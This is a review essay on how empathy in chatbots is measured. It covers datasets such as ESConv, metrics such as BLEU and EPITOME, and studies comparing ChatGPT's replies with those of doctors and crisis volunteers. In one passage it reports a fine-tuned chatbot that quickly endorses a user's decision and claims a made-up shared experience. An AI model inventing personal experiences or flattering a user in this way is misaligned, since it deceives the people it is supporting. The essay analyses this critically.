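Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, argued that an empathetic reply is only one part of emotional support. Someone who has just lost a job may also need help seeing the problem clearly and deciding what to do next. Their dataset, ESConv, contains 1,053 conversations between a help-seeker and a supporter. The conversations average about 30 messages, which gives the supporter time to find out what is wrong before responding to it.

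Supporters followed three stages adapted from Clara Hill's theory of helping skills: exploration of the problem, comforting, and action. In Hill's second stage, insight, the helper offers new interpretations of the client's behaviour. Liu and colleagues replaced this stage with comforting because they thought interpretation too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters.

Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies, so the labels record what the supporter meant to do. Questions made up 21% of messages, affirmation and reassurance 16%, and suggestions 16%. The rest were self-disclosure (9%), reflection of feelings (8%), information (6%), restatement (6%) and other messages, such as pleasantries (18%).

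The supporters in ESConv were crowdworkers, though only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training for the role. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which uses ESConv as its public sample of real human support, notes that professional counselling norms discourage self-disclosure and small talk, both common in peer support. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) found 330 citations of the dataset by June 2025.

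In ESConv, help-seekers rated the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. These ratings are the dataset's most valuable feature because a recipient's own report of how their feelings changed is a much more direct measure of benefit than a stranger's empathy rating.

Still, the figure of 1.9 points probably overstates what the supporters achieved. The researchers selected conversations partly on the result, since one criterion for keeping a conversation was a fall of at least one point. They also reviewed 130 conversations that met the other criteria but not this one, concluded that most of these help-seekers had misread the scale, and kept 92% of these conversations after revising the scores. The revisions may well have been right, but they make the ratings less independent of the researchers. There was also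 no comparison group, and some people might have felt calmer after spending 23 minutes writing about the problem even if nobody had replied.

Liu and colleagues then used the dataset to fine-tune BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot. One version learned to choose a strategy before writing a message to fit it. Crowdworkers chatted with this version and another, then said which they preferred. In 100 comparisons with the original BlenderBot, the new version won 73, lost 20 and tied 7. Against a version that picked strategies at random, it won 56 and lost 36, which suggests that the timing of a strategy matters as well as its wording. The researchers reported only preferences for these chatbots, not before-and-after distress ratings, which were the dataset's best measure of benefit.

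In one of Liu and colleagues' sample conversations, a user is worn out by a friend who drinks all day and wonders about cutting off contact for a while. The fine-tuned chatbot calls this "a great idea", says it would do the same, and later claims to have been in the same situation. The user says the chat has helped. Liu and colleagues present the conversation as an example of more supportive replies, and it is more coherent than the original BlenderBot's attempt, which drifts into talking about itself. But the chatbot endorsed the decision after a handful of messages, without asking whether the friend was in danger, and it made up the shared experience. Under the scheme, these messages count as affirmation and self-disclosure, two recognised forms of support.

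### Scores without raters

Developers who test a new model version every day can't wait for human ratings each time, so they also reported automatic metrics, most of them borrowed from other language tasks.

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a model finds the human listener's actual reply. If the model gives the words of that reply the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pN)^(1/N)

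Fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues cut the generative model's perplexity from 28.0 to 21.2, which means it got better at predicting what crowdworkers write. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. The calculation doesn't use the model's own replies.

*BLEU*, which comes from machine translation, does look at them. It counts how many of the reply's words, and of its runs of two, three or four words, also occur in a reference reply written by a human:

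BLEU-N = length penalty × (m1 × m2 × … × mN)^(1/N)

Here m1 is the share of single words that match, m2 the share of two-word runs, and so on. The penalty applies only when the reply is shorter than the reference. Rashkin and colleagues reported the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, usually given on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a user writes that her father's operation went badly and she can't stop shaking. The human listener in the dataset answered, "Oh no, I am so sorry to hear that." One chatbot replies, "That sounds terrifying. Is anyone with you right now?" Another replies, "Oh no, I am so happy to hear that." All three replies have nine words, so neither chatbot is penalized for length.

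| Matches with the reference | "That sounds terrifying…" | "…so happy to hear that" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two-word runs | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three-word runs | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 | 3 | 76 |

The caring reply shares only the word "that" with the reference and scores close to zero, while the cruel reply differs from the reference by a single word. A good translation usually resembles the reference, but bad news can have many good replies, and most of them have few words in common.

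BLEU and human raters ranked two of Rashkin and colleagues' models in opposite orders. Their fine-tuned generative model, when given a guess at the speaker's emotion, had an average BLEU of 4.4 and a human empathy rating of 3.16. The model trained only on Reddit had a higher BLEU, 5.0, but a lower empathy rating, 2.31. Rashkin and colleagues knew that BLEU was an unreliable guide to the quality of dialogue, and reported it partly to see how well it matched human judgement.

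*Distinct-n* measures variety by dividing the number of different runs of n words in a system's output by the total number of words. A chatbot that answered "I'm sorry to hear that" 100 times would use 5 different words in 500, giving a distinct-1 score of 0.01. A low score is a useful warning, but random words would score very well, so a high score doesn't prove quality.

*Emotion accuracy* is the share of test conversations in which the system identifies the emotion word the speaker started from. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model learns from the labels during training but doesn't see them in the test. With 32 labels, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Some errors hardly matter, such as confusing "afraid" with "terrified", which are separate labels. A system may also identify fear correctly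 and still give an unhelpful reply.

Later metrics were designed to measure empathy itself. EMP-EVAL, from 2023, combines automatic estimates of emotion, cognitive empathy and emotional empathy, and needs no human-scored examples. Such a metric doesn't depend on a single reference reply, as BLEU does, but it still doesn't measure how the text affects the reader.

### EPITOME: coding what a reply contains

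*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a coding scheme that adapts older scales for face-to-face therapy to short written exchanges. The scheme divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms, and a coder scores each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong).

*Emotional reactions* express warmth, compassion or concern. In reply to someone about to have an anxiety attack, "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at a feeling, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names one. *Interpretations* show an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong. *Explorations* ask about something the person hasn't said. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit any post, while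 "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong. A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

The case of the man with the tight chest shows what these rules reward. He received a soothing reply that told him to rest. A second chatbot could instead have written, "Chest tightness that lasts for hours can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now and unlock your front door."

| Mechanism | Soothing reply | Ambulance reply |
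|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 1 (offers company, names no feeling of its own) | 0 |
| Interpretations | 2 (names his humiliation and dread) | 0 |
| Explorations | 2 (asks specifically what hurt) | 0 |
| Total out of 6 | 5 | 0 |

Another coder might score the soothing reply a point higher or lower, but the gap between the two replies would remain. EPITOME is meant to measure expressed empathy, and the ambulance reply expresses none, so its low score is correct. The total doesn't measure the quality of a reply. The scheme doesn't penalise good advice either, since adding "I'm really worried about you" would raise the ambulance reply's score to 2 without changing the advice.

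Eight crowdworkers, each trained by phone and on 50 to 100 practice posts, coded 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, for empathy. Their average kappa was 0.69, slightly above the roughly 0.60 that earlier researchers had reported for empathy in face-to-face therapy. Clear definitions and training can evidently make coders fairly consistent. It became more important to know how far experts agree on such schemes, including the later Lend an Ear scheme, once language models began to do the scoring.

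Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to assign the codes and ran it on 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, where supporters averaged only 1.09 out of 6. Strongly empathic replies received 45% more likes than replies with no empathy, but strong explorations received 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies. Judging supporters by likes alone would therefore discourage them from asking questions, which a distressed person may need. These are correlations, and neither a like nor a reply shows that someone was helped.

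The automatic coder was roughly 80% to 90% accurate overall, but it seemed to rely little on the post being answered. Whether a reply is empathic depends on that post, so a coder that can't see it should do much worse. When the researchers removed the post, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on every mechanism. The loss was larger, up to 8 points, on a stricter measure that gives the rarer scores equal weight, so the post did carry some information. Lee and colleagues report a later finding that EPITOME classifiers don't always use the context and instead rely on phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) mentions the same problem. A developer who used such a classifier to evaluate a chatbot could therefore reward it for stock phrases it had learned from EmpatheticDialogues.

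Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that recipients might perceive empathy differently from coders. They judged it difficult and ethically risky to ask people in distress for ratings. They defended coding partly by saying that psychotherapy research finds a strong correlation between expressed empathy and good outcomes. Elliott and colleagues' later figure for that correlation was only 0.28, and it comes from therapists with their own clients rather than strangers exchanging single posts.

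### Scales made for machines

Under EPITOME, "I also have anxiety attacks" followed by a description of the fear counts as a strong interpretation because it shows understanding through shared experience, but the statement is false when a chatbot writes it.

In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) adapted the Therapist Empathy Scale, which observers use to rate therapists, into the Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication (ESHCC). They removed references to voice and gesture and added an item called "fallacy avoidance", on which a system loses marks for implausible claims about its own experience. For example, a chatbot may say that some people find chamomile tea helps them sleep, but it shouldn't say that the tea helps it sleep.

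The scale has ten items, each rated from 1 to 7 by someone who reads the whole conversation. Besides fallacy avoidance, they cover:

- concern, warmth and expressiveness
- acknowledgement of the person's feelings
- attunement to the person's inner world
- understanding of the person's way of thinking and of their feelings
- acceptance of those feelings
- responsiveness

Concannon and Tomalin chose third-party raters because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Only one user ever has a given conversation, but any number of observers can read it, and researchers can compare their scores. Concannon and Tomalin also questioned asking about fluency alongside empathy, since a person moved by bad news may stumble over their words and seem more empathic as a result.

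The ESHCC gives developers more detail than a single score, but its items reflect judgements about how a chatbot should behave. A system scores higher on responsiveness if it follows the user's lead and doesn't steer the conversation towards its own agenda. The man with the tight chest wanted to talk about his humiliation, so an observer might well give a low score on this item to a chatbot that kept returning to the ambulance. Concannon and Tomalin caution that 7 on every item isn't necessarily ideal. They published the scale before validating it and called for a large study of how consistently people could apply it.

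On the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS), published in 2024, users themselves rate a system they have just used, moving a slider from 0 to 100 for each of ten statements. The statements form two factors, or groups whose answers tend to rise and fall together: emotional responsiveness, and understanding and trust. Scoring these separately can distinguish a system that seems warm from one that seems to grasp what the user wants. The sliders also allow finer distinctions than a five-point scale, though nobody knows whether a user who chooses 73 means anything different from one who chooses 70. Including trust is awkward because users can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

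### iEval: the person who chats also rates

Svikhnushina, Filippova and Pu (2022), in *iEval*, objected to having one person hold the conversation and another judge it. Their example is a guest who complains that a hotel room is too cold. An observer who likes cool rooms may think the complaint trivial and so misjudge the reply.

Each participant received a short scenario from EmpatheticDialogues, imagined feeling the emotion in it, and chatted about it with four chatbots in random order. Each chatbot answered at least three times. The participant then rated it from 1 to 5 on empathy, politeness, likability, repetitiveness and making sense. Finally, the participant sorted the four chatbots into "bad", "okay" and "good". This direct comparison reduces the problem that participants may use the 1-to-5 scale differently. The researchers ran 240 sessions, each covering both a positive and a negative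 scenario.

BlenderBot, by far the largest of the four models, ranked first in both positive and negative scenarios. MEED, a mid-sized model that explicitly represents the intentions behind empathic replies, beat a plain model of the same size in positive scenarios but lost to it in negative ones. A single average would have hidden this reversal, which matters if people turn to chatbots mainly when they are upset.

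Svikhnushina and colleagues also examined which qualities predicted the final ranking. Making sense had the largest coefficient, at 1.01, compared with 0.35 for empathy and −0.32 for repetitiveness. The weakest chatbot, MIME, illustrates why coherence mattered so much. A participant played a woman alone at night who was hearing strange noises, and in its second reply MIME told her that this was "a good thing to be in the world". When chatbots differ this much in coherence, overall preference is a poor measure of empathy, and the same must have been true of many comparisons in this period. Modern language models nearly always make sense, so the 2022 coefficients may not apply to them.

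iEval moves closer to a recipient rating without quite reaching it. The participants took part in the conversation, but they were acting out somebody else's experience. A person pretending to be afraid can notice that a reply is dismissive, and yet has no real fear for a good reply to ease.

### Stock replies and the single empathy score

In their review, Lahnala and colleagues found that papers on empathy in text often left the term undefined or measured it with a single rating. Even papers that described several sides of empathy often rated only the emotional one. As evidence of weak construct validity, they cite an attempt to use EmpatheticDialogues and a second dataset to predict empathy in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling. The two datasets proved insufficient, but they should have been more useful if they had captured the same thing as the counselling scores.

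To test what the usual ratings could miss, Lee and colleagues imagined a program with only two replies, "I'm happy to hear that" for good news and "I'm sorry to hear that" for bad. If each rater sees only one exchange, every reply looks empathetic, relevant and fluent. The repetition becomes obvious only to someone who reads many replies together.

Real systems resembled this program. The researchers gave 5,255 prompts from EmpatheticDialogues to nine systems trained on that dataset, including the original, and counted how many different replies each produced.

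| Source | Different replies to 5,255 prompts |
|---|---|
| Human listeners | 5,201 |
| EmoCause (2021) | 4,795 |
| Original EmpatheticDialogues system | 2,614 |
| SEEK (2022) | 1,009 |
| CEM (2021) | 795 |

Five of the eight later systems were more repetitive than the original, although their developers had added components for emotion, common sense or outside knowledge. All nine systems also used less specific words than the human listeners did. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this either, because raters don't say which aspect of empathy decided their preference.

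Lee and colleagues used a model built for trainee counsellors to score how deeply a reply reflects the user's meaning. The model may not suit casual chat, and even the human listeners scored poorly on it. Lee and colleagues did not check their metrics against human judgements, and they say this should be done before the metrics are used as a benchmark. Their count of repeated replies is easier to interpret, though variety across conversations matters little to a user who writes only once.

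### Which criticisms the newer schemes answered

Several of the schemes predate the critiques, so they are better seen as partial solutions to the same problems than as replies to them.

| Scheme | Who judges | What they judge | How it defines empathy | Separate scores for parts of empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues ratings | Third party | One reply | One short question | No |
| EPITOME | Trained coder | One reply and the post it answers | Three mechanisms with examples | Three |
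| ESConv ratings | Help-seeker | Whole conversation | One question on empathy and understanding | No, but distress before and after |
| iEval | Participant playing a role | Short conversation | One sentence | No |
| ESHCC | Third party | Whole conversation | Ten described items | Ten |
| PETS | User | Use of a system | Ten statements | Two |

The lack of a definition of empathy was the easiest fault to fix. Someone who disagrees with an EPITOME score can point to the rule and the phrase they dispute, which they can't do with a rating of 4 out of 5 alone. EPITOME, the ESHCC and PETS also replace the single empathy question. iEval keeps it, but its other four questions helped show how much coherence affects people's preferences. ESConv, iEval and the ESHCC all cover more than one reply, so their raters have a chance to notice repetition within a conversation.

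Construct validity, meaning whether these measures capture empathy itself, remained weakly supported. Agreement between EPITOME's coders doesn't establish it, and the link to likes and follows is evidence of approval. The ESHCC had no validation study when it appeared. The two PETS scores are based on factor analysis, which can show that ratings of certain statements vary together without showing that the system understood anyone.

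Lahnala and colleagues suggest borrowing a more direct test from psychology, in which an observer writes down what another person is thinking and feeling, and researchers compare this with the person's own account. They knew of no work on language technology that had tried it. Emotion accuracy roughly approximates this test, because the speaker supplied the label, but one label out of 32 leaves out nearly everything a person might want understood. The man with the tight chest would count as "ashamed" or "afraid", and a system could predict either label correctly without detecting that he might be having a heart attack.

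## Language models compared with doctors and counsellors, from 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, seldom wrote the incoherent replies that had spoiled earlier comparisons. Researchers could now show raters a chatbot's reply and a professional's, without revealing who wrote each, and ask which was more empathic. Raters usually chose the chatbot's reply, often by a wide margin. The significance of this result depends a good deal on which professionals wrote the other replies and who the raters were.

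### 195 questions from Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 random questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers' questions. The researchers pasted the questions into fresh ChatGPT sessions, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from the answers. For each question, three health professionals from a team of five read both answers in random order, picked the better one, and scored each from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

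| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average empathy score | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies averaging 4 or more for empathy | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Average quality score | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies averaging 4 or more for quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

The raters preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 88 of ChatGPT's replies (45.1%) and nine of the physicians' (4.6%) as empathetic or very empathetic, which required an average score of at least 4 out of 5. The tenfold ratio depends on that cut-off, since a physician's reply that averaged 3.7 counts the same as one that averaged 1. The 1.5-point gap between the average scores is a better summary, and it is still large.

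One questioner had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that would need urgent care. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy, compared with 2.33 for the physician's.

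Another questioner had run into a metal bar and hurt their head. The physician listed eight warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any developed within 24 hours. The raters scored this reply higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), yet all three preferred ChatGPT's, which had scored twice as high for empathy. It's only one case, but it suggests that raters can prefer a warmer reply even when they think the other has better information.

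Ayers and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their study. The five raters were also coauthors, nobody had validated the scales, the raters did not assess accuracy separately, and the patients did not rate the answers.

### Pooling the comparisons

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared language models with health professionals on material from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot was rated significantly more empathic than the professionals. A slightly different set of 13 had data that could be pooled, giving a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Howcroft and colleagues translate this into a 73% chance that people would perceive ChatGPT as more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison.

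The individual results vary so much that the average is hard to apply to any particular setting. In this selection, a positive number means the chatbot did better.

| Who wrote the human replies | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Volunteer physicians on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Licensed mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
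| Reception nurses | GPT-3.5, supervised by a human | 0.79 |
| Doctors, nurses and other staff answering their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Neurologists answering common questions on multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Howcroft and colleagues reported an I² of 97%, meaning that an estimated 97% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The confidence interval therefore describes the average result across studies and is a poor guide to what the next study will find. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged a difference of 1.03, but the reported variance between studies (0.19) implies that the true difference would be between about 0.2 and 1.9 in most settings.

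Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Some of the studies at serious risk used data from Reddit, whose users may not resemble ordinary patients. In others, a human checked the chatbot's output before anyone else saw it, so the scores did not reflect the chatbot's work alone. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, most often a single question.

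The exception, *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, used the CARE questionnaire. Its raters were 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis, who did not know which answers came from ChatGPT. They scored ChatGPT's answers only 1.38 points higher than the neurologists' on a scale from 10 to 50, and were no more satisfied with them. Using a proper questionnaire may have reduced the advantage, but the study also differed from the others in its raters and in covering just four questions, for which a group of neurologists had prepared the human answers.

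A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), covered ten studies and pooled four of them, finding a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). Six of the ten also appear in Howcroft and colleagues' review, so the two reviews agree partly because they share studies. Richter and colleagues did not preregister their review or use a formal tool to assess risk of bias, and their article is inconsistent about which four studies they pooled.

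In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study, patients rated answers from GPT-4 and from a panel of specialists. They scored GPT-4 at 4.18 for empathy and the specialists at 2.70. Physicians who read the same answers flagged a few of GPT-4's as potentially harmful, though the specialists had made more harmful suggestions. The patients had rated the flagged GPT-4 answers highly too, so their ratings were a poor way of catching dangerous advice.

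Nearly all of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* repeated the Reddit comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings than the chatbots' in every area except references to sources. GPT-5 received more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini, a chatbot of the same generation.

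### Crisis-line volunteers

People who answer crisis lines should be harder to beat than doctors on a forum, because their role is to listen rather than mainly to give information. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. Each account came with two replies, one from GPT-4 and one from a human. Participants rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one.

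In the first two experiments, the human replies came from members of the public. Ten people replied to every account, and the researchers kept only the five most compassionate writers but all of GPT-4's replies, which favoured the humans. GPT-4 was still rated higher in the first experiment, at 4.08 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. In the third and fourth experiments, the humans were five trained volunteers from a crisis line in Toronto. GPT-4 scored 4.08 in the third and the volunteers 3.47. Its lead in that experiment was 0.83 points when participants did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

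In the fourth experiment, where every reply was labelled, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4's replies scored higher than the human replies on all three. The gap was largest for caring (3.24 against 2.69), although caring is the part of empathy that a language model can least claim to have. In all four experiments, GPT-4's lead in compassion ratings was larger for replies about bad experiences than for replies about good ones.

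In a supplementary comparison, participants rated the selected members of the public as no less compassionate than the crisis volunteers. Training and experience on a crisis line made no visible difference, so the task probably didn't measure what the volunteers are good at. They train for telephone calls, where they can adjust when they hear a caller hesitate, but here they wrote one paragraph to a fictional stranger who could not reply. The experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 writes more compassionate-sounding paragraphs than these volunteers, but they don't show how it would do on a crisis line.

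### What the raters responded to

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused Ayers and colleagues' material to find out why ChatGPT scored so well. They randomly selected 65 of the questions and recruited members of the public online, 1,454 of whom passed the checks on attention and understanding. Each participant read one question with one reply and rated the reply as if they were the patient. The researchers varied the real author and the stated author separately, so some participants read ChatGPT's replies labelled as a physician's, and others read physicians' replies labelled as ChatGPT's.

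| Reply | Stated author | Empathy | Quality | Liking | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.86 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT's | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.45 | 3.58 |
| Physician's | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| Physician's | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT's text scored about 1.0 point higher for empathy than text written by people. Labelling a text as a chatbot's lowered its score, as Morris and colleagues had also found in 2018, but only by about 0.3 points, so ChatGPT's text kept most of its advantage.

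The four rows fall in the same order on every measure, and a fifth rating, of how good the reply was, followed the same pattern. ChatGPT's replies may have been better in all these ways, or participants may have formed one overall impression and based all five ratings on it. In that case, the "empathy" score largely reflects how good they thought the reply was. The clinicians in Ayers and colleagues' study did separate empathy from quality to some extent, since their scores for the two correlated at 0.59 for physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's.

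Eleven trained students scored the replies for 13 features on a three-point scale to see how the text differed. They did not know that a chatbot had written some of the replies.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
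| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

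The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, and several of the next largest also concerned how much trouble the writer appeared to take. Validation, which people most readily associate with a sympathetic chatbot, ranked only eighth. Rubin and colleagues argued that attention matters to people because the giver has to give something up to provide it, but ChatGPT seemed to have taken its time while giving up almost nothing.

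A feature can differ greatly between two sets of replies without causing the higher ratings, so Ruben and colleagues separately tested which groups of features predicted empathy scores. For ChatGPT's replies, the predictors were a "relationship-oriented" group, which included validation, reassurance and active listening, and a group made up of collaborative language and not seeming hurried. For the physicians' replies, they were a similar relationship-oriented group, which here included not seeming hurried, and a group that combined clear structure with encouraging follow-up. Emotional wording evidently matters as well. The groups explained 62% of the variation in physicians' scores but only 22% in ChatGPT's, possibly because ChatGPT's replies were all rather alike.

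### One gap, two effect sizes

Ruben and colleagues also compared the two sets of replies without regard to the label. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 for empathy, with a standard deviation of 0.80, and the physicians 2.60, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The usual effect size, the standardised mean difference, divides the gap by the two standard deviations combined:

pooled standard deviation = √((0.80² + 0.76²) / 2) = 0.78

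d = (3.25 − 2.60) / 0.78 = 0.83

Ruben and colleagues report an effect size of 0.56. They used a formula for paired data, which is reasonable because each question had one reply of each kind. The formula divides the average difference between the paired replies' scores, 0.65, by the standard deviation of those differences, which works out at about 1.15. Dividing their test statistic, 4.51, by the square root of the number of pairs, 64, gives the same result.

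Both figures are correct, but 0.83 compares the gap with how much scores vary from reply to reply, while 0.56 compares it with how much the gap itself varies from question to question. By the usual labels, 0.83 is a large effect and 0.56 a medium one. Comparing 0.56 with Howcroft and colleagues' 0.87 would wrongly suggest that Ruben and colleagues found a much smaller advantage, because the comparable figure is 0.83, which is nearly the same. The figures in the table of features also come from paired data, so they are best compared with one another.

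Averaging ratings can also inflate an effect size. Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' scores for each reply before calculating how much the scores varied. Averages vary less than individual scores, so the same 1.5-point gap gives a larger d. This probably accounts for part of their d of 1.91.

### Length

ChatGPT's replies to the Reddit questions were four times as long as the physicians', which alone might make the physicians seem hurried. Ayers and colleagues checked this using only the longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT 71.4% of the time when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. Length therefore appears to explain some of the preference, and it could explain more than this comparison shows, because the longest quarter began at only about 62 words, less than a third of ChatGPT's average.

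A fairer test is to make the chatbot write less. In one study in Howcroft and colleagues' review, ChatGPT answered questions about plastic surgery both in full and in brief. Medical students rated its full replies as significantly more empathic than those of the surgeons and their staff, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from the humans' (P = 0.125). The study was small enough that the interval around its GPT-4 result ran from −0.09 to 1.75, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Shortening the replies probably removes part of ChatGPT's advantage, but this study can't show whether it removes all of it.

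More researchers could have controlled for length by adding one line to the prompt. Nov, Singh and Mann asked ChatGPT to use roughly as many words as the human had in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), although they were studying trust and whether people could tell if a person or ChatGPT had written a reply, not empathy.

A longer reply may deserve a higher rating, because a frightened person may want the explanation that a 17-word reply leaves out. But the message that could save the man with the tight chest was 20 words long. It told him to call an ambulance and unlock his door, and its directive, hurried tone was appropriate.

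### Volunteers, paid doctors and patients' own doctors

The physicians on Reddit answered strangers anonymously and without pay, perhaps between other jobs. Ruben and colleagues warn that their replies probably don't represent how doctors write to their own patients. If lack of time and obligation explains the low scores, doctors with more of a stake in the exchange should score higher.

In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 239 questions about autism from a Chinese platform where patients pay for consultations. Three senior physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 scored 3.64 for empathy and the paid physicians 3.13, a gap of about half a point, compared with one and a half in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot scored 3.11, about the same as the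 physicians. However, the raters found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them in 46.9% of evaluations, against 34.9% for GPT-4 and 18.3% for ERNIE Bot. Payment may explain the smaller empathy gap, but the language, condition and model also differed between the two studies.

Only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review had professionals answering their own patients with access to their records, and the two had opposite results. GPT-4 led by 0.48 on messages to internal medicine clinics, where raters first decided whether a draft was usable and could then give empathy as a reason. *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to answer 31 messages that patients had sent to their own dermatologists. Ten reviewers, who did not know the source of the replies, greatly preferred the dermatologists'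 replies and rated them as significantly more empathic. The difference in empathy ratings was clear among the physician reviewers but not statistically significant among the three who were not physicians.

This result would be expected if knowing the patient helps, since a dermatologist can refer to last month's biopsy and GPT-3.5 cannot. But the study was small and tested an old model, and its authors removed ChatGPT's statements that it could not give medical advice, which may have made some replies read oddly. Because the two results conflict, it's unclear whether chatbots have any advantage over a patient's own doctor, which is the comparison that matters most to a clinic considering a chatbot.

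The other study that favoured humans was also in dermatology. In *Conversational AI in health*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 18 people with real skin concerns chat live with what they all believed was a chatbot. Ten were actually chatting with a dermatologist, and the other eight with Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, whose replies a dermatologist corrected where necessary. Of three kinds of empathic language, only appreciative language differed significantly between the two groups, and the dermatologists used more of it. Li and colleagues had not set out to compare performance, and they point out that their prompt did not ask the model for empathy.

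### Written words and other people's judgement

Raters in all 15 studies judged written text. In the study with reception nurses, patients heard the chatbot's answers aloud, but the raters read a transcript. Doctors also show concern by nodding, leaning forward or allowing a silence, which raters cannot judge from text. Comparing text is reasonable for a service that works by message, but it provides little evidence about consultations in person. Howcroft and colleagues found no study that compared a voice-based chatbot with professionals.

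No rater in the 15 studies was the person who had asked the question. The closest substitutes were patients with the same condition, and their ratings were mixed. People with multiple sclerosis slightly favoured ChatGPT. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients who rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease found the doctors more empathic (P = 0.003), while physicians who rated the same answers saw no difference.

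In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages asking for information, the physicians' and the chatbot's replies had the same median empathy score of 4, though the spread of scores slightly favoured the physicians. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated 49.5% of the physicians' replies "mostly trustworthy", the second-highest trust rating, compared with 11.7% of the chatbot's.

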